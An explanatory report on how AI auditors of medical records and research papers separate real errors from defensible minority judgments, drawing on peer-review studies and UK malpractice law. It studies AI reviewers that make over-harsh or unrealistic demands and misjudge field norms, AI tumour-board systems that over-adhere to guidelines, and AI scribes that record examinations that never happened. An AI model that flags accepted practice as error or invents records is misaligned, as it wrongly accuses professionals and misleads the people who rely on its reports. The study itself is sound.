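# How AI reviewers can tell a professional's error from a defensible disagreement

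## What it means to call a professional judgment a mistake

An AI auditor is an AI system that checks a professional's finished work or decision for mistakes, such as a doctor's notes on a patient, a research paper, or the code behind a statistical analysis. Each report by the auditor that an act, omission or claim was a mistake is called a flag. Some flags point to plain errors, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose. Others point to choices that most of the profession would not have made but that a competent minority would make and defend. Readers often can't tell from the wording which kind of flag they are looking at, even though a doctor's reputation or a paper's standing can depend on the difference.

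Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, already uses an AI reviewer during ordinary visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which runs behind the electronic medical record. Whenever a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medications, a language model checks the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red brings up a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on. In a story that Michigan Public (2026) carried, a Nairobi clinician named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri credited the tool with helping her catch it and said she would have missed it "on any other day."

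Researchers now use AI auditors on a larger scale. The AI conference AAAI ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 2026). Google opened a tool called Deep Review to the public in October 2026, after pilots on more than 15,000 manuscripts. The tool flags mathematical errors, logical gaps and unsupported claims (Buntz, *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors*, 2026). Google DeepMind is also developing a peer review tool with the publisher Springer Nature (Times Higher Education, *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool*, 2026). The mathematician Tim Gehrunger writes that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them (Proofs and Prompts, *AI reviews are the new normal*, 2026). A World Bank team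 has released an AI agent that makes more than 60 checks on research code and sorts its findings by severity (Torres, *No. 034* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, 2026).

### False statements, slips and poor judgments

Flagging something as a mistake can mean that a statement is false, that somebody carried out a plan wrongly, or that a judgment fell below an acceptable standard. Each claim requires different evidence to test.

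A false statement is usually the easiest mistake to test, because it can be checked against a fact. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker for published AI papers. In *To Err Is Human*, they give the example of a paper that reported a dataset as having 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million, which anyone can check by looking up the dataset. Mathematical statements can be checked just as reliably. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes asking a model to check one of his own papers. The model flagged a proof that misdescribed the kernels of certain maps (a kernel records which inputs a map sends to the same output). He checked the proof himself and confirmed the error.

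Even in mathematics, a reviewer can overstate a mistake. Gehrunger sorts the counterexamples found in mathematics papers into three grades. A major error forces the author to rework a central claim, a minor error has a simple repair, and in an "edge" case the author's intent is clear but the literal wording leaves a gap. For example, a theorem that should exclude zero but doesn't is false as written, though every reader may know what its author meant. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, 28% fell into the edge group and 6% into the major one.

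A slip is a failure to carry out one's own plan. For example, a doctor decides on 5 milligrams but types 50, or an analyst writes that a study excludes children but runs code that includes them. A reviewer can find a slip by comparing what the person planned with what they did. A reviewer who only reruns the code will repeat the slip without detecting it. Torres summarises an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science, in which 85% were computationally reproducible, meaning that rerunning their code gave the published numbers, but 26 had substantive coding errors.

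Comparing what a professional did with the plan is not always enough, because professionals sometimes depart from a plan on purpose, such as when a patient refuses a test or a new finding changes their assessment. A reviewer then has to judge the departure as a new decision.

It is harder to decide whether a judgment was good enough, because there may be no fact or document that settles it. The reviewer has to draw a standard from what competent members of the profession do and accept under their working conditions. Penda's staff faced this problem when they tuned AI Consult. They made missing vital signs trigger a red alert, reasoning that no examination could count as complete without them. In early tests, the tool also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues did not think those alerts were unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too drastic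 a change in how the clinics recorded histories. Penda therefore chose a more lenient threshold, which changed the standard applied to the same gaps in the notes.

A disputed judgment can also look like a false statement. In 2026 a widely shared post presented 872 "major errors" that the model Claude Opus 5.5 had flagged in astrophysics papers. The first concerned a 2015 paper on how the mass of galaxies relates to their heavy-element content. According to the flag, the paper's simulations agreed with observations only if one mixed calibrations, the rules that astronomers use to turn measured light into chemical abundances. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports the reaction of Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist. Torrey found the paper's claim of a match perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and objected that the proposed correction relied on a single calibration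 that the field generally avoids. Although he had co-written one of the papers that criticise the claim, he would not call it an error.

Bianchi and colleagues avoided such disputes by telling their models not to comment on experimental design, novelty or writing quality. An auditor of medical care can hardly do the same, because so much of a medical record consists of decisions about what to test for and whether to treat.

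An error is a false statement, a slip in carrying out a plan, or a judgment that no competent body of the profession would defend given what was known at the time. A defensible minority judgment is a choice that most of the profession would not make, but that a competent part of it would make and can support with reasons. A habit that a few doctors share but none can justify does not qualify. A false accusation occurs when the auditor flags something as an error that was not one, for example by misreading a correct formula or mistaking a defensible minority judgment for a blunder.

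Three related terms come from law and health research. The standard of care is the level of skill and care the law requires of a professional. In English law, a responsible body of opinion is a group of competent practitioners whose support can show that a practice was not negligent. Practice variation means differences in how professionals handle similar cases that the cases do not explain. For example, one surgeon may operate on nearly every patient with a given complaint while a colleague in the same hospital operates on half.

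### Counting right and wrong flags

Precision and recall measure how well an auditor performs. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that it flags.

Suppose a stack of patient files contains 10 real errors. An AI auditor raises 12 flags, of which 8 point to real errors and 4 are false accusations. It misses the other 2 errors. Its precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Now suppose the hospital sets the auditor to report only its most confident findings, and it raises 5 flags, all correct. Precision rises to 100%, but recall drops to 50% because the auditor now misses 5 errors.

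Precision is easier to measure than recall, because people can check the flags. Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 flags in published AI papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. Measuring recall requires knowing every error in the material, including those nobody has found, so researchers often plant errors themselves. Bianchi's team planted 90 in copies of five papers, and their checker, which ran on GPT-5, caught 60% of them on average. Newer models have much higher recall. On a benchmark of errors in policy evaluation papers, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) found in *Verifying the Verifiers* that the best recall rose from around 30% to 99% in about a year and a half. But recall doesn't measure false accusations, so an auditor that flagged every line would reach 100%.

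Both numbers also depend on a reference standard, the expert labels against which an auditor's flags are scored. Careful experts will all give a miscalculated sum the same label, but they are less likely to agree on a medical decision. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied two outpatient clinics in Nigeria where health workers drafted care plans and could revise them after feedback from a language model. To judge the plans, the team had on-site physicians examine and treat the same patients, used laboratory tests to check for common conditions, and had academic physicians later review a subset of the notes. A laboratory test can show whether a patient had an infection, but not whether a plan was acceptable given what the health worker knew, and a physician who has examined the patient may judge that differently from one who has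 only the notes.

The choice of experts can therefore distort the score. If the labels record only what most specialists would have done, every defensible minority judgment in the files counts as an error. An auditor that flags all of these judgments will then score high precision, even though those flags are false accusations.

### Two urologists

Low-risk prostate cancer usually grows slowly, and many men who have it die of something else. Surgery or radiation can cure it but can also leave a man incontinent or impotent. The alternative is monitoring, which doctors call active surveillance. The urologist holds off treatment, repeats blood tests and biopsies on a schedule, and generally advises treatment if a biopsy suggests the cancer has become more aggressive. The National Cancer Institute cites a study of more than 8,000 monitored men in which just under half had definitive treatment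 within five years. In 2012 monitoring was still a minority choice in the United States. Urology Times reported that it was used in about 40% of low-risk cases from 2010 to 2013.

The two cases that follow are invented.

In 2012 urologist A sees a man with low-risk prostate cancer, explains the options and their risks, and recommends monitoring instead of surgery. The man agrees. A orders every blood test and biopsy in the monitoring plan on time, and no result reaches the plan's threshold for treatment. Seven years after the recommendation, the cancer spreads.

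Urologist B sees a similar patient in the same year, gives him the same explanation and makes the same recommendation. The plan requires the same repeat tests. B never orders them and records no reason in the file. Seven years later this man's cancer spreads too.

An AI auditor then reads both complete files, from the first biopsy to the scans that show the spread, and flags each for "failure to treat." This could mean either that the urologist should have operated in 2012 or that he or she should have noticed the cancer advancing in later years and treated it then.

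The auditor also had information that neither urologist had in 2012, which can distort the review in two ways. Hindsight bias means judging an event to have been more foreseeable because one knows that it happened. A reviewer who has seen the scans may read an ordinary biopsy report from 2012 as a warning. Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. A reviewer may judge the decision to be bad because of the spread, even without thinking that anyone could have foreseen it.

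Outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of decisions, even across thousands of patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomized trial of AI Consult in 16 Penda clinics. Experts who reviewed a sample of the records were more likely to find the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and patients' outcomes depend on much besides the care they receive in the clinic.

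One remedy is to give the reviewer only the decision-time record, which is the case file up to the moment of the decision. For A's recommendation, the cutoff is in 2012, before the first repeat test. B's file needs one cutoff at the same recommendation and another at each date a test was due.

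## How often AI reviewers mistake accepted practice for error

An auditor can have the right file, with the outcome removed, and still go wrong because it lacks knowledge of the field's norms. The most detailed evidence on this comes from science, where some journals publish their reviewers' reports and researchers can compare them with an AI reviewer's. Kim and colleagues did so for 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in the physical, biological and health sciences. They built AI reviewers on three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) and gave each one the pre-review manuscript and any supplementary files and code. Each AI reviewer could raise up to five criticisms per paper. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that the AI reviewers and the journals' human reviewers had made of papers in the scientists' own subfields.

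The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They then rated how much each correct criticism mattered and, if it mattered at all, whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
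|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer and about as often as the worst. Their correct criticisms tended to matter more, which is why GPT-5.2 leads the last column. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, so the labels contain some error.

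Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied 600 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences and five purpose-built AI reviewing systems. They counted a criticism as invalid if it was fabricated, misread the paper or made an unreasonable request. About 3.6% of Reviewer2's criticisms were invalid, compared with 16.2% of CycleReviewer's. Reviewer2 also found 64% of the critical flaws known in each paper, while the human reviews found 31%, so finding more flaws doesn't have to mean raising a larger share of invalid criticisms. Both invalid-criticism rates are probably too low, because an AI model judged validity and was reluctant to reject any criticism, especially a generic one.

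None of these percentages specifically measures how often AI reviewers mistake accepted practice for error. An incorrect criticism may be a simple misreading, and scientists may well have marked a criticism correct if it described the paper accurately but presented normal practice as a fault.

### Missing field norms

Kim and colleagues found 260 written comments in which the scientists described a specific weakness of the AI reviewers, and sorted the comments into 16 categories.

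| Weakness of the AI reviewers | Comments |
|---|---|
| Missing the norms of the field | 54 |
| Over-harsh, out-of-scope or unrealistic demands | 46 |
| Calling something missing that the paper contains | 37 |
| Repeating the other AI reviewers | 28 |
| Vague or long-winded criticism | 24 |
| Citing evidence published after the manuscript | 9 |
| Ten other categories combined | 62 |

Commenting was optional, so the counts show which complaints came up most but can't be used to calculate error rates. Still, the two most common categories, with 100 comments in total, both concern criticisms that usually described the paper accurately but misjudged how serious the issue was.

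One of the 54 comments on field norms concerned a paper from LHCb, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN. The physicists extracted their signal by fitting the data with a curve whose shape came partly from simulations. GPT-5.2 objected that an outside reader could not reproduce the result because the paper did not list the fit's fixed values or supply a machine-readable version of the fit. The specialist who rated this criticism agreed that the paper leaves these details out but called the criticism irrelevant. The collaboration keeps such files internally, and the field does not expect authors to publish them, except in special cases such as data prepared for theorists.

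GPT-5.2 was right that the paper omits the values, and its criticism would be reasonable in a field where authors routinely post everything needed to rerun an analysis. Particle physicists don't follow that rule, so it was a mistake to hold them to it. Checking the flag against the paper would confirm it, and only somebody who knows the field's publishing rules could see that the omission was normal. One can argue that particle physicists ought to publish more, but that is a complaint about the whole field, and these authors made no error by following its rules.

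The LHCb practice is standard in its field, so it is easier to recognize as acceptable than a defensible minority judgment. An auditor that fails to recognize standard practice will presumably do even worse with practices that only a competent minority follows.

Other cases in the same category are less clear. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of farming and biodiversity for making global projections from weak models. The factors used in the projections explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in the data, depending on the model. The specialist replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!", and called 36% impressive. That answers the criticism for models near 36%, but it doesn't explain why a model that accounts for 5% of the variation can support a global projection. The study had also acknowledged that its models did not fully meet their assumptions.

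In a paper on bacterial communities, GPT-5.2 objected to the claim that the results fell on a "universal" line, because the experiments covered a single system. The specialist said that researchers in the field would not read the word as a claim to a universal law, but agreed that the authors should state the limits more clearly. The specialist called the criticism "harsh, but correct." Some of the 54 comments therefore describe flags that were partly right, and an auditor that dropped every flag of this kind would lose some useful ones.

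### Unrealistic demands and later evidence

In many of the over-harsh criticisms, the AI reviewer asked for something the authors could not have provided. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a brain-imaging study for using gene-expression maps from healthy donors to explain changes in patients with psychiatric and neurological disorders. The specialist accepted that this was a limitation but saw no way for the authors to fix it, and Kim and colleagues add that no comparable map of patients' brains exists. GPT-5.2 asked for a full fitting recipe and scripts that would exactly regenerate the results of an optical spectroscopy paper. The specialist pointed out that the authors had shared all their datasets and averaged repeated measurements, and asked what else they could have done.

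A human reviewer would more often ask authors to mention such a limitation in the discussion. The difference between a limitation and a mistake matters for an auditor too, because an auditor who reports a mistake accuses somebody of doing the work badly, even when the same facts could be reported as a limitation.

Nine comments relied on evidence that did not exist when the authors wrote their papers. In 2022 a team claimed that its neural network outperformed many traditional methods of calculating the energy of an electron gas. Claude Opus 4.5 cited a 2024 paper to show that the network did not beat one of the leading methods. The specialist thought the objection was sound but marked it incorrect, because the evidence appeared two years after the manuscript and the results had been good for their time.

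Kim and colleagues regard this weakness as a by-product of their experiment, since a reviewer of a new manuscript has no later literature to cite. But an auditor of old papers or medical records always has later literature available, as their AI reviewers did. Their reviewing tool can filter citations by date, which would have removed the 2024 paper. The filter would not necessarily help in another of their cases, where Claude Opus 4.5 faulted an early model of polymers for departing from a practice that became established only after that work was done. An AI reviewer can learn such a standard in training and apply it without citing anything.

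The 37 complaints about supposedly missing material are different because the AI reviewer was wrong about what the paper contained. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on future air quality in China had failed to correct a known bias in climate models, but the paper devotes an equation and several lines of text to that correction. Gemini 3.0 Pro reported that a paper on a new MRI scanner lacked a description of its imaging methods, apparently because the section describing them had no heading of its own. Rereading the paper is enough to catch these errors, even without knowing the field's customs.

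### Agreement between AI reviewers

Agreement among AI models may be weak evidence that a criticism is correct, because different models make the same criticism more often than different people do. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper and calculated the share of pairs that made the same point about the same part of the paper. The share was 20.9% for reviews by two different AI models and 3.4% for reviews by two different people.

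Part of the gap arises because the AI reviewers made fewer criticisms, averaging about four per paper compared with about nine for the human reviewers. Two reviews that make the same four points match on 4 of 16 possible pairs, or 25%, while two that make the same nine points match on only 9 of 81, or 11%. Relative to these maximums, the AI reviewers still come much closer to complete agreement than the human reviewers.

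One paper compared a machine-learning method trained on 133 atomic structures with another trained on 133,500. All three AI reviewers objected to the comparison, and they may well have been right. But models with similar training can share a gap in their knowledge, such as not knowing what CERN publishes, and in that case their agreement adds little evidence. A hospital that runs three models over a patient's file should not count three matching flags as three independent opinions.

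A flag can also be sound when only one reviewer raises it. In the 600 machine-learning papers, 84% of the valid flaws that human reviewers found were each raised by a single reviewer. Loc and colleagues report that the AI model that checked flaws against the papers upheld 94% of these and 96% of those that several reviewers had raised, so the number of reviewers who noticed a problem is a poor guide to whether it exists.

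### Flagging only objective mistakes

Bianchi and colleagues limited their checker to mistakes with a clear right answer, which is one way to avoid disputes over accepted practice. One model flagged possible mistakes, and a second checked each one and removed those it judged false.

Of the 316 flags that survived, people confirmed 263, or 83%. That is about the same share as the scientists judged correct in the AI reviews of *Nature*-family papers, although the two studies used different models, papers and raters. The restriction still left some wrong flags, but it made them easier to refute, because an author can show the working and anybody with the necessary mathematics can check it without asking what the field finds acceptable.

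Two details of the design may have affected the figure. The study's authors checked the flags themselves, and they drew their 60 papers from those in which the checker had already reported at least one potentially substantive mistake. They judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be potentially substantive, so about two-thirds were slips that would not change how anyone read the results.

The restriction also excludes some serious errors. In the code submitted with one of the *Nature*-family papers, GPT-5.2 found that the authors had used their test data to choose which version of their model to report. Test data should stay untouched until the end, because a version picked for its score on them will look better than it is. A specialist confirmed the finding. The error could be classed as either a question of experimental design or an objective mistake, so a checker told not to assess design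 might well skip it.

The 60% recall that Bianchi's team measured therefore applies only to objective errors, since all 90 planted errors were of that kind. The checker caught 67% of the planted errors in formulas but only 54% of those in cross-references. Its recall for design faults should be close to zero because it was instructed not to report them. Limiting a checker to objective errors suits proofreading papers better than auditing medical care.

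### Harsh ratings and strict guidelines in medicine

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested whether a language model could grade chatbot safety as clinicians do. Language models played users with varying levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Three clinicians used a scoring guide called VERA-MH to judge each conversation by professional standards on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. They rated each aspect as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. GPT-4o then rated the same conversations with the same guide.

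GPT-4o disagreed with an individual clinician in 232 of 1,350 comparisons. In the most common type of disagreement, with 46 cases, GPT-4o's rating was high potential for harm and the clinician's was best practice. Taken alone, these cases suggest that GPT-4o mistakes good practice for harmful practice.

The full counts don't support that reading. GPT-4o gave the most serious rating, high potential for harm, where a clinician gave a milder one in 53 cases, including the 46. The reverse happened in 61 cases. Overall, the model used that rating slightly less often than the clinicians did (21.8% of its ratings against 23.9% of theirs). The clinicians disagreed with one another in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, almost exactly as often as the model disagreed with them. Their most common disagreement was also between best practice and high potential for harm.

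The scoring guide probably explains some of these large jumps, because a single serious failing gives the whole aspect the worst rating, however good the rest of the reply is. Two raters who disagree about whether one sentence encourages the user to seek help can therefore end up at opposite ends of the scale. The aspect on guiding users to human care has many such requirements, and there GPT-4o was harsher than the clinicians' consensus in 10 of 75 cases and milder in 4.

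Evidence from cancer care suggests more clearly that AI reviewers are too strict. Hospitals often decide on treatment at a tumour board, a meeting of specialists from several fields. Liu, Wang and He (2026), in *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, reviewed 29 studies of AI in such decisions and found that AI systems agreed with the boards in 62% to 76% of cases. Agreement was highest where guidelines gave a clear answer, and lower for rare cancers, for older or frailer patients, and where doctors had to weigh a treatment's benefits against the patient's quality of life.

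The review describes a recurring fault it calls guideline over-adherence, in which the AI recommends the treatment in the guideline even if the patient has a condition that makes it unsuitable. In a study it summarises of gynaecological cancers, the AI consistently favoured more aggressive treatment than the boards, which more often considered quality of life. Another of its examples, a study of 179 patients with stage II colon cancer, fits this description less well. ChatGPT-5 tended to recommend more treatment than the board did, but according to the review it did so most in younger and healthier patients, who are the least likely to have a condition that rules treatment out.

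These systems gave advice before a decision and did not flag finished ones, but an auditor that worked the same way would flag each departure from the guideline. Some of those flags would come from missing information. Liu and colleagues note that boards sometimes overruled the AI for good reasons, such as other illnesses, earlier side effects or the patient's wishes, that the researchers had not given the system. A better model would not solve that problem if the doctor never wrote the reason down.

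### False alarms that turned out to be correct

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and count a sound flag as a false accusation. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) came across this in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, while testing how well language models check answers against source documents. They changed one fact in passages that answered a question, for instance by turning a 48% rise in attendance at basketball games into a 35% rise. One model answered the question from the altered passages. Other models and a second copy of the same one then checked the answer against the original passages and flagged any factual error.

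An automatic label recorded only whether each answer had adopted the planted falsehood. If a model flagged an answer that had not, the flag looked like a false alarm. A person examined 25 of these apparent false alarms. In 22, the model had found some other real error, in 2 the label was wrong, and 1 was unclear. For example, a model correctly flagged an answer that avoided the planted falsehood but credited the US securities regulator with an accounting rule that the source attributed to a different body.

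The models in this test were GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the 25 flags was a clear false alarm, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 12%. One person reviewed the flags, and the sample was chosen to explain the apparent false alarms, not to estimate how common real ones are. The task was also limited to comparing a text with its source, which requires no knowledge of professional norms. The result mainly shows that a reference standard can be too narrow to score an auditor fairly.

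The study of *Nature*-family papers would have had the same problem if it had used the human reviews as its answer key. No human reviewer had raised anything similar to 26% of the AI criticisms, so all of those would have counted as false alarms. But the scientists judged 82% of them correct, about the same as for the criticisms that human reviewers had also made, though fewer were highly significant.

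Some of the problems the AI reviewers found were serious. A paper on a wireless health-monitoring patch reported a sensor that took up to 800 readings per second. Gemini 3.0 Pro opened the submitted code and found a half-second pause in its main loop, which limits the device to about two readings per second. The specialist said that a human reviewer would not have opened the code to find this, and that if the code was right, the paper's core data were wrong.

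Clinicians may overlook errors in a similar way. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for a doctor to sign. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products, producing 565 notes. Two products documented physical examinations for telephone consultations. Claude Opus 5 searched all the notes for errors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute every important candidate error, with a third model to break ties, and 618 findings remained.

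A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 of these findings in a blind review, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The physician also reviewed nine candidates that the models had thrown out and judged all nine to be real failures, so in these cases the AI reviewers had been too forgiving. A model had originally proposed all 30 items in the physician's review as errors, and the physician rejected only one. Because the review included no items known to be correct, we can't tell from it how readily the physician would have rejected a bad flag.

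A preprint by a scribe vendor, summarised by Fox and colleagues, reports that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. Either the automated reviewer flagged too much or the clinicians missed many errors. Clinicians could plausibly have missed errors such as invented examinations, which a tired reader can skim past but which are easy to check against a transcript. That explanation is less convincing for disputes about judgment, which a transcript can't resolve.

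### Instructions and newer models

How often an AI reviewer objects to accepted practice also depends on what it has been told to accept. Fox and colleagues had a model review 1,295 candidate errors twice, with the same evidence and settings but different instructions. Under the strict instructions, the model was to reject any candidate it could defensibly refute, for instance because the wording followed a documentation convention or the scribe had drawn a reasonable inference. The model upheld 9.3% of the candidates under these instructions and 79.0% under looser ones.

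The choice of model mattered as well. With the strict instruction, Claude Opus 5 on its own upheld at least one error in 27.8% of a sample of notes, and GPT-5.5 did so in 54.8%. Across all the standards tried, the share of notes found to have an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Because the rate depends so much on the model and the standard, a hospital learns very little about its doctors if it is told only that an auditor found errors in half its records.

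The 45 scientists evaluated models from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. To track progress without repeating 469 hours of work, Kim and colleagues released PeerReview Bench, a set of 78 papers on which an AI model grades the criticisms instead of the scientists. Its precision score is the share of criticisms that the grader considers correct, significant and well evidenced. GPT-5.4 scored 93.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71.5%.

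Those scores are hard to interpret, because the AI grader scored the reviewers higher than the scientists did, by margins that varied widely between models. It gave GPT-5.2 a score of 88.9%, compared with 60.0% from the scientists. The figures were 75.5% and 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53.4% and 50.2% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. In a check on individual criticisms, AI graders had agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with one another. But since most criticisms in the study were correct, a grader that approved nearly everything would also have agreed with the scientists most of the time. An AI grader may also be missing the same knowledge of field norms that the reviewer is missing, in which case it would approve the CERN criticism for the same reason that GPT-5.2 made it.

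AI reviewers now catch a much larger share of planted errors, but that doesn't show how often they mistake accepted practice for error either, because a planted error is wrong by any standard. The disputed astrophysics flag about heavy elements in galaxies came from Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any the 45 scientists rated. It made much the same kind of mistake as the earlier models, insisting on a calibration that specialists in the field generally avoid, though a single case can't establish a rate.

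## How malpractice law decides what counts as acceptable practice

Courts have long distinguished unusual choices from bad ones. A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor's care fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. Judges and jurors rarely know enough medicine to set the standard themselves, so they listen to expert witnesses, who often disagree about what a competent doctor would have done. How courts handle that disagreement varies by country.

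### Bolam and the responsible body of opinion

In 1954 John Bolam, a patient at Friern Hospital in London, agreed to electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure. His doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, did not have staff hold him down and did not warn him that he might break a bone. The seizure fractured both his hip sockets, and he sued.

Practice at the time varied widely. A distinguished psychiatrist testified for Bolam that it was "foolhardy" not to restrain him, according to *A responsible body of medical men*, by MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims. Other experts approved of what the doctor had done. Many psychiatrists opposed relaxants, and some thought holding a patient down could make fractures more likely.

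The judge, Mr Justice McNair, told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that "a responsible body of medical men" skilled in the field accepts as proper, even if other doctors take the opposite view. He added that a doctor could not "pig-headedly" carry on with an old technique once nearly all informed opinion opposed it. The jury found for the hospital.

Under the Bolam test, a court doesn't have to decide which group of doctors is right, and the group that supports the defendant's practice can be small. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted the practice of about 11 specialist spinal surgeons when the country had more than 1,000 orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons.

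The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied the test strictly in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1983). Two consultants thought their patient probably had tuberculosis but might have Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that would need early treatment. Instead of waiting for the result of a tuberculosis test, they had a tissue sample taken from her chest. She did have tuberculosis, and the procedure paralysed one of her vocal cords, which can happen even when the surgeon operates properly. The trial judge found the consultants negligent because he preferred the evidence of the patient's expert, who thought tuberculosis had been the obvious diagnosis. The Lords held that a judge's preference for one respectable body of opinion over another does not prove negligence.

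An AI auditor can easily repeat the trial judge's mistake by flagging every departure from what it would have done. Those flags only show which school of thought it prefers.

### Errors of judgment and illogical opinions

Doctors sometimes defend a decision by calling it an error of judgment. In *Whitehouse v Jordan*, an obstetrician had pulled five or six times with forceps before switching to a caesarean section, and the baby suffered severe brain damage. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning said that a professional's error of judgment is not negligence, but the House of Lords rejected that statement in 1980. Lord Fraser explained that an error of judgment is negligent if a reasonably competent doctor taking ordinary care would not have made it, but not otherwise. The obstetrician still won because the Lords did not think the evidence showed he had pulled too hard. An auditor therefore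 can't settle whether a decision was an error by classifying it as a "judgment call".

Bolam also left open what a court should do when respected experts defend a practice for bad reasons. The House of Lords addressed this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, had two short episodes of severe breathing difficulty in hospital. A nurse called for a doctor each time, but none came. Patrick seemed to recover both times, but then his breathing failed and his heart stopped, leaving him with brain damage.

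The hospital admitted that a doctor should have come. But only a breathing tube in Patrick's windpipe would have prevented the damage, and the doctor said she would not have inserted one even if she had come. The court therefore had to decide whether not inserting the tube would have been negligent. Five experts for the family said that any competent doctor would have inserted it. The hospital's experts answered that inserting a tube carries risks and that Patrick had seemed well between the episodes.

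Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court need not accept an opinion just because distinguished experts hold it. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a conclusion they can defend. In the rare case where their opinion can't withstand logical analysis, the judge may reject it. He found that the opinion of the hospital's experts had a logical basis. The family therefore lost, even though they had called five experts.

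One of the older cases he relied on, *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master*, concerned solicitors in Hong Kong. They commonly paid for a property in return for a promise from the seller's solicitor to deliver the documents later, and in this case the seller's solicitor ran off with the money. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Hong Kong, held that paying in this way was negligent even though almost every solicitor did it, because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid.

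### What patients have to be told

McNair also suggested to the Bolam jury that a doctor who believed a treatment was a mentally ill patient's only hope might not be at fault for playing down dangers he thought minimal. Brooke (2015), in *Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)*, writes that a judge today would be much more concerned about the patient's right to know the risks.

The UK Supreme Court established that right in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, was small and was expecting a large baby. Her doctor did not tell her that diabetic women have a 9% to 10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during a vaginal birth. The doctor thought Montgomery would ask for a caesarean if she knew, and that caesareans were not in women's interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

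The court held that the Bolam test did not apply to the doctor's failure to tell the patient about the risk, so the doctor would have been negligent even if every obstetrician in the country had kept quiet about it. Doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any material risk of a recommended treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

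That left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable, a question the UK Supreme Court took up in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch, aged 39, entered hospital in 2012 with severe chest pain and test results compatible with pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. Fluid had also collected in the sac. When the cardiologist Dr Labinjoh saw him during his second stay, he told her he had no chest pain. She neither prescribed nor mentioned an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis. He went home three days later and died the next day, after the fluid compressed his heart.

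Dr Flapan, an expert for the family, said that cardiologists usually prescribe these drugs even to patients without pain, because reducing the inflammation also reduces the fluid. Dr Bloomfield, for the health board, saw no benefit unless the patient was in pain, and pointed to McCulloch's history of stomach trouble, which the drugs can aggravate. No clinical trial had settled whether the drugs affect the fluid. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable or illogical, so he could not find Dr Labinjoh negligent for not prescribing them.

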